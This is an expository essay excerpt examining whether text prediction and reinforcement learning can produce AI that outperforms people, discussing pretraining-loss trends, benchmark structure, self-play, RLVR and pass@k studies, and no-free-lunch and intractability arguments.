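Cotra, the forecaster behind the biological estimates discussed earlier, and Denain analysed the data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Other reasonable fits put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. At the faster rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor at 0.69 in just over five months.

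How much the acceleration means depends on what came before it. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by only 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The slow trend line therefore averages an early drop and a long stall. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart the same way on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, noting that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which came nearly three years earlier.

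In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation that fits this well: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The fall in loss would then be OpenAI catching up, and the fast rate should not last. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, only that any other explanation has to be better. Anthropic's figures give it some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 but with a less obvious break in the trend, partly because it had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

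The test data raise other doubts. OpenAI took them from its own codebase and admits that there are few of them. Private code has a large advantage because no model can have read it on the internet. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5* called it "a very good held out", meaning a test set kept out of training. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Recent models train on more code, so they might improve on code without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokens tend to be longer and so harder to guess, which would make the flat years look flatter than they were but wouldn't explain a fall two years later.

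Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides evidence on Ord's point about code. He measured the losses of 19 models whose weights anyone can download, using web pages, code and miscellaneous text from after the models were trained. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and it made little difference which one he used. This is reassuring about code in general, but it cannot show that OpenAI's small sample is representative.

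Ivanov mainly wanted to know how much ability the loss doesn't measure. He compared the loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Among models with equal losses, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. OpenAI's models also improved while their loss barely moved. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, gives o3 a score of 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 that December.

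The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss fell steeply but neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching break, according to Techkoll. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work on a problem, and benchmarks reward this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), still calls the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds later.

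So the loss is informative, but it is at best a partial measure of what a system can do. Anyone who argues that lower loss alone will produce systems that outperform humans at every task has to explain why benchmark scores did not improve faster when the loss began to fall faster.

### One ability or many?

The argument from prediction would be stronger if a model's abilities rose together, as people's mental abilities tend to. Psychologists summarise that pattern as a general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the same pattern in 591 language models, using 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

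Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor was closer to intelligence or to achievement. A pupil can do well on every exam by reasoning well or by having studied all the subjects, and test scores alone do not separate the two. A less interesting reason for the scores to correlate is that some models were much larger than others and had far more training. Abilities that improve with size will correlate with each other, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children.

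Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the idea of a single scale to practical use in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which supplies the method behind the ECI. Each model gets one number for capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above that should score 88%. This lets researchers compare models that have no benchmark in common, such as an old model that fails every current benchmark and a new one that gets full marks on every old benchmark. A single number per model reproduces most scores fairly well, which would be surprising if the abilities were unrelated. But the method assumes that ability has one dimension, so it cannot show that there is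 only one.

Greg Burnham looked for other patterns in benchmark scores in an analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The largest was again general capability. After removing it, he found that the next largest separated models that were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at one extreme. All these models were first trained to predict text on broadly similar data, but they ended up with different strengths, probably in large part because of their developers' later training choices.

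Progress can also be uneven over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It did not speed up on the fourth, which came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on similar problems.

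Even a perfect correlation would not establish that models beat people at everything. Three models might score 70, 80 and 90 on a law exam where people average 60, but 10, 20 and 30 on a spatial puzzle where people average 95. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is better than people at law and far worse at the puzzle. A common factor shows that a better model will probably be better at both tasks. It doesn't show how much better a model must be to outperform people on the puzzle, and that amount can differ for every task. The benchmarks also cover only a selection of tasks, mostly ones that a computer can pose and mark, and include very little physical work such as plumbing.

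### Can a predictor of people surpass people?

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can be much harder than writing it. He was replying to the common objection that a system trained to predict human writing can become at most as good as the humans who wrote it. Someone who picks the primes 89 and 97 can easily multiply them and write "8633 = 89 × 97". A model that reads from left to right is given 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method can practically factorise the product on ordinary machines.

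Much of what people write also records events they did not control. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment turned out, so a perfect predictor of such papers would have to know more about nature than the scientists did before they ran the experiment. A person can also spend a week writing a paragraph that the model has to predict token by token.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that predicting text demands no more than human-level ability. He did not claim that training would produce a perfect predictor, and he explicitly said that a GPT would not learn to factorise large numbers this way. The earlier arithmetic about averages applies here too, because lists of numbers with their prime factors make up so little of the internet that failing on all of them would barely raise the average loss.

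Models surpassed people years ago at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. That model was poor at most other things people do with text, so outperforming people at prediction doesn't make a model better than them in general. Supporters of the argument can reply that people are bad at this unusual task, so a model doesn't have to be very good at it to beat them. That seems right, but nobody knows how much better than people a model must be at prediction before it outperforms them in general.

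A second form of the objection concerns what the model writes, regardless of what it has learned. Given the opening of a weak student's essay, a perfect predictor continues it with the kinds of mistakes a weak student makes. If it reproduces human answers in the proportions people give them, its average answer is only as good as the average human answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a way round this in *Transcendence*. They trained small networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games, with no information about which moves were good. One network was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They rated the networks in games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two reached about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from.

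The networks' success depended on how they chose their moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among four worse ones, 15% each. A network that samples from these probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. Zhang and colleagues lowered a setting called the temperature, which raises every probability to a higher power and rescales the results, so the network almost always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. This works like a vote among thousands of players, in which individual blunders cancel out.

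Voting works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake, the network makes it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. A rating of 1500 is ordinary for an amateur, and chess masters are rated several hundred points higher. At most, voting picks the best of the moves people already play, so it cannot find one that hardly any of them would consider.

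The mathematical results that OpenAI associates with a loss of 0.76 show that a system built on a text predictor can go beyond its sources, since no human authors had the answers. But prediction alone may not explain these results, because OpenAI also trains its models by trial and error after pretraining, and that training doesn't rely on human examples.

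## The argument from trial and error

A text predictor learns from what people have written, while reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of what it tries. When the reward doesn't depend on human examples, there is no obvious reason for improvement to stop at the human level.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) draws the boldest conclusion from this, hypothesising that intelligence and all its abilities serve the single purpose of getting as much reward as possible. Its four authors all worked at DeepMind and include Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo.

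### One reward, many abilities

To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and bluff rivals who might steal them. It gets no separate reward for memory or social skill. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that is similarly rewarded only for cleanliness. The robot would do better if it understood speech, because it could learn from conversations when to expect mess, and better still if it could persuade young children to make less.

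"Reward is enough" suggests that the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. In its most extreme example, an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. The agent would first have to tell pebbles from other stones and pick them up. To collect more, it would have to find the right beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. To collect a great many, it might need to recruit people, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery or build a corporation.

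This is the any-target claim with the added condition that the environment must be rich enough. In the bit-string example, only the first five bits affected the score, so selection never improved the other five. In the natural world, almost anything an agent learns might one day help it find food or pebbles.

A learner may not discover what the best possible pebble collector would do. Running a corporation would bring in more pebbles than spending an afternoon on the beach, but an agent that has never tried anything like it gets no reward to steer it there. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how fast a learner will acquire an ability, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. They conjecture only that powerful agents in complex environments will in practice become intelligent.

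"Reward Is Enough" also argues that human data probably won't be enough. For example, a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its guesses where its knowledge is weakest and find behaviour that nobody has recorded.

People sometimes confuse this argument with the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. *Reward is enough* is instead about the abilities that result from pursuing a goal, so it could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false. For example, perhaps no number captures what it is to be a good friend, but an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles in a world full of people might still become very clever.

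### Two objections

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot represent several aims. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted average, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the plans earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two plans always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot pick the third, which is the compromise.

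The best reply is that a single number need not be an average. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the plans earn 0, 0 and 4, so the compromise gets the highest reward. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an agent that has learned one fixed combination may have to learn again when priorities change. But the agent can observe its owner's current priorities, and the reward can depend on them. Their objection is a good reason to design rewards carefully, especially where safety is one of the aims, but a much weaker reason to expect a limit on ability.

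The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objected in *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis explains any outcome. Whether a squirrel buries a nut or eats it at once, one can say that the squirrel did what was rewarding, so the hypothesis does not predict which it will do.

Silver and colleagues had already conceded that some specially chosen reward can produce any behaviour at all. They made the stronger claim that a simple reward will produce abilities nobody designed it to produce. An experimenter can test this by fixing the reward, the environment and the amount of training in advance. The general hypothesis is harder to test because nobody has defined a "rich" environment or a "powerful" agent, so a supporter can always blame a failure on the environment or the agent. Roitblat's complaint is fair against the general hypothesis but not against particular cases, and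 the cases tested in board games had very good results.

### Self-play

Early versions of AlphaGo started by studying thousands of games between human players. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a successor that studied none. It began with a neural network that knew nothing about Go and repeated the following loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses this to explore how the game might continue. The program then plays one of the moves that the search favoured.
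2. The rules decide who won.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes for better games to learn from.

The later program AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the loss for each position as

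(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, pₐ is the probability the network gives that move and πₐ is the probability the search gives it. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates the result at 0.1. The search looks ahead and changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the player goes on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the second is 1.23. Training pushes the estimate towards 1 and the network's probabilities towards those from the search, where the second term would reach its minimum of 0.80. Next time, the network will immediately suggest a move that previously took a search to find, and the new search can start from there and look further. The program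 can therefore keep improving without a better player to copy.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days on four processors, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. After 40 days it was also stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, though 5,000 specialised chips were generating games for it at the time. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It rediscovered the most popular human openings along the way. (People have since found strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.)

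None of this needed human games, because the rules of Go supply everything the loop requires. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate any line of play. Each game takes little enough computation that a program can play millions, and the result is always clear. Self-play also helps because the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner. One side nearly always wins in Go, so even two players moving at random produce a result to learn from.

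Few activities outside games have all these features. Cooking, for example, has no exact rules, and a robot can't cook a million dinners in an afternoon. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn over months or years from the measurable consequences of what they do. A fitness assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. Sutton's talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Amii, 2025) presents the essay's main ideas and describes a shift from learning solely from human data to learning from a system's own interactions. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this kind of learning. The proposal solves the problem of a fixed supply of human data, but learning this way is slower than in simulated games, and the signals are far less reliable than the result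 of a Go game.

### Checking a language model's answers

Mathematics and programming fall between Go and cooking in how easily a computer can check results. Many of their tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and reliably by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program against tests. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

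In a common version of the method, known as GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The "advantage" of answer i is how far it beats the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If one answer out of four is right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If three of the four were right, each right answer would have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A success on a hard question therefore counts for more than a success on an easy one.

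Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so bad steps in a solution that happened to succeed get as much credit as good ones. Over many questions, these errors should mostly average out, because bad steps appear more often in answers that fail.

When all four answers are wrong, the mean is zero, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of answers a zero-advantage group. The bit string that scored only when all ten bits were ones had the same problem. Self-play in Go avoids it because every game has a winner, but a model given a question that is far too hard for it can fail on every attempt.

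### New ability, or better use of old ability?

This kind of training makes models more useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have similar pretraining losses, yet o3 scores far higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open models that Ivanov measured also improved at equal loss. Better prediction can't explain these gains, but reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it encourages probably caused many of them.

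Most benchmarks, however, score a single attempt, so a model can improve its score by becoming more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally, without becoming able to solve new ones. To distinguish greater reliability from new ability, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

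A base model, before this training, might solve one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

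Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
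| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the success rate on the first attempt nearly tripled, but the range of problems the model could solve shrank. Given enough attempts, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and kept improving. A language model has far more possible moves than a Go player, so it relies on pretraining to narrow them to sensible ones, and it rarely strays far from these. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, however, extended the range of problems the small model could solve.

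A model given a very large number of attempts can get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one more than a fifth of the time. Luck helps a base model more than a trained one because its wrong answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems solved. The same pattern appeared in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably exaggerates the effect but doesn't explain all of it.

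Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that most such training was too short. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps, on tasks that included more than mathematics and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that ProRL expanded what the model could do on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but that its gains levelled off on others.

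Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of the ProRL researchers, then compared ProRL's models with their base model in *The Invisible Leash*, question by question, with up to thousands of attempts on each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base never did, but failed on 175 that the base had solved. On a graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the first-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but this was not a new skill, because the base model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the base model had.

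The limit may be partly due to how widely a model explores. ProRL took 16 answers per question and stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted its progress by taking 512. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a group of 16 contains a right answer only 1.6% of the time, but a group of 512 does 40% of the time. The larger group therefore lets the model learn from attempts that would otherwise have taught it nothing.

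### Evidence from controlled experiments

Nobody can be sure what a commercial model's pretraining data contained. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a model only on a small invented language of letters. Its rules replace strings with single letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" shrinks to "bc" and then to "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ending on the right letter. For some of the problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed.

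The model began to combine steps, rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems. Before training, it had solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. A pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that nobody had shown it and that training had never required.

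These shortcuts were new procedures, not just recombinations of complete solutions the model already had. But the problems were hard only because space was limited, and with more of it the original steps would in principle have been enough. The experiment therefore shows a model becoming more efficient, not solving problems that its old methods never could. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, and never appeared reliably when the pretraining data rarely showed one simplification following another.

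*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how sharply the outcome of reinforcement learning can depend on the starting point. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so together they turn 52817 into 28175 and then 58175. All three models could do each operation nearly perfectly but never solved a test problem that mixed them. Reinforcement learning changed nothing for two of them, because they never found a right answer to learn from. The third, Gemma-3-1B, had by chance solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate on the test from zero to 48%. A hundred worked examples of mixed problems were enough for reinforcement learning to work on the other two as well. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, got 6% right after the examples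 and 45% after reinforcement learning.

Much of the earlier disagreement is consistent with this account. If a model already finds full solutions fairly often, training mostly makes it more reliable. If it has the necessary skills but only occasionally combines them, training can teach it to do so consistently. If it never succeeds, it needs some other help first. Cai and colleagues gave their models a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of the models' ability in each of three rounds, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by half a point with reinforcement learning alone.

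Some recent results on both sides are weaker than they look. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from 64 attempts at each of 30 problems that reinforcement learning "sharpens" but "does not expand". *KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that does multi-step research tasks. After training, the model's best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen may be too few to show whether it would.

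Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what a model was likely to write but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. Both findings could be right, since training may add some features and leave others unchanged.

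The dispute is partly about words. In principle a language model gives every possible text some probability, so one can describe any improvement as a change in probabilities. Suppose a proof takes 20 unusual steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. The whole proof then has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and in practice will never appear. If training on easier problems raises that rate to 50%, the proof appears about once in a million attempts, even though the model could produce every step before the training.

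Reweighting can create ability when easier problems provide rewards for the steps along the way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that reward creates ability only together with search, interaction or new information. AlphaZero's search gave it much more help than a language model gets if it only samples answers and learns which ones passed.

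### Results beyond known mathematics

Competition problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't show that such systems can go beyond what people have worked out. Results from autumn 2026 showed that they can in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

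The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions, and a version of that proof for the proof checker Lean. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample.

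It is unclear how much trial and error contributed to these proofs, because OpenAI uses both pretraining and reinforcement learning and the public record doesn't show the effect of each. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model a very large number of attempts at the same problems, but OpenAI has not released the model that wrote the manuscripts.

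## The mathematical arguments against

Some theorems limit what any learning process can do, however much data or computing power it has. Critics of AI use them to argue that optimisation cannot produce human-level systems, let alone systems that outperform people at everything. Most of the theorems are correct, so the disagreement is largely about whether their assumptions fit the problems that people and machines face.

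### No free lunch

In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data when their results are averaged over every possible problem. The result excludes training cases because any method can memorise them.

Suppose a learner has studied many mushrooms and must now say whether two new ones are edible. The correct answers could be any of four combinations, and the theorem treats these as equally likely whatever the earlier mushrooms were like. The table shows how many answers each guess gets right.

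| Guess | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every way of guessing gets 50% of the new mushrooms right on average. Studying the earlier mushrooms doesn't help, because under this assumption they carry no information about the new ones. Under the same assumption, someone who has seen a thousand sunrises and concludes that the sun will not rise tomorrow does as well, on average, as someone who concludes that it will.

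Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar result for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Let two methods, a and b, each test m different candidates. If f is a way of assigning scores to the candidates, and d is the list of scores that a method finds, then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over every possible f. In the earlier bit-string example, selection easily beat guessing because the score counted ones and so gave partial credit. Over all possible ways of scoring the 1,024 strings, keeping improvements works no better than keeping changes for the worse.

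No method, including blind optimisation, is best on every conceivable problem. A learner can do better than chance on some problems only by doing worse on others. Which problems it does better on depends on its inductive bias, the expectations built into it before it sees any data.

### Real problems have patterns

The theorems assume that every possible problem is equally likely, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one list in 10³⁰ can be produced by a program more than a tenth shorter than the list.

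Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real data are nothing like this (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, 2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, and for real data it tends to be low. For example, a Qwen3 model compressed the later news articles to less than a tenth of their size. If all files of the original length had been equally likely, it would essentially never have compressed one that much.

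Neural networks also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models tend to generate simple sequences even when their weights are random, before any training. They also found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, so a general preference for simplicity can help with many kinds of problem. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to every combination of inputs, so choosing one uniformly at random would practically never produce a given simple rule. Networks with random weights produced simple rules far more often, because a great many weight settings produce the same simple rule.

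Engineers can add more specific biases. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose layout suits natural images and makes them easier to train on photographs. He adds, following the philosopher David Hume, that learning from experience works in our universe but need not have. No theorem guarantees that the kind of simple rule a network tends to learn will fit the world in every field, and several simple rules may fit the same training data, as with the red doors in the maze.

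### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The no free lunch theorems concern all possible problems, so critics need a separate argument about the ones people face. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They try to prove that learning to behave like a person is intractable, meaning the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

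They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples that pair a situation s with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If ten behaviours out of a thousand suit each situation, that chance is 1%, and the program only has to beat it by a small margin ε(n), such as 1/n². Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human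 thought is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve one. The task in Hirahara's problem is to determine, from example questions and their yes-or-no answers, whether a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

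If Ingenia had a fast learning method, it would solve this problem as well:

1. Treat each question as a situation and its answer as the human behaviour, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it beats coin-tossing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is very probably none.

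Since Hirahara's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's must be too. They infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that engineers could not build language, reasoning and perception separately and then combine them, because that would be another fast way to solve the whole problem.

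### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy says the error is in the first step. Hirahara's questions and answers can follow almost any rule, so the learning method has to cope with all of these. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on Hirahara's examples, and then the third step would give wrong answers.

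He shows the problem by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled images. Every step of the proof stays the same, yet networks have learned to classify ImageNet. The same proof would also imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable, when it is trivial. Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that some rules are too hard for any efficient method to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

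Restricting the theorem to human behaviour would not repair it. If a program that generates human behaviour exists, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then one very fast method for Ingenia's task is to print that program without looking at any data. Nobody knows the program, and finding it may be extremely hard, but intractability in this formal sense depends on whether a fast method exists, not on whether anyone can find it. Intractability also applies to families of problems, and the theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour is one of the hard members of this family.

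One could look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow complicated algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so well that nobody can infer the method from the results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that learning becomes easier if the training data include their intermediate steps. Leaving those steps out can make learning impossible, but only in the uninteresting sense that nobody can predict a coded message without its key.

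Van Rooij's side has stressed that the theorem does not cover every rule, since a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. Guerzhoy notes that this still admits a great many rules that have nothing to do with people. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection and write that "sooner will the sun die out" than machine learning produce AGI. They accept in a footnote that AI may predict human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. That would exempt ImageNet, but the proof does not distinguish a narrow task from the whole of human behaviour.

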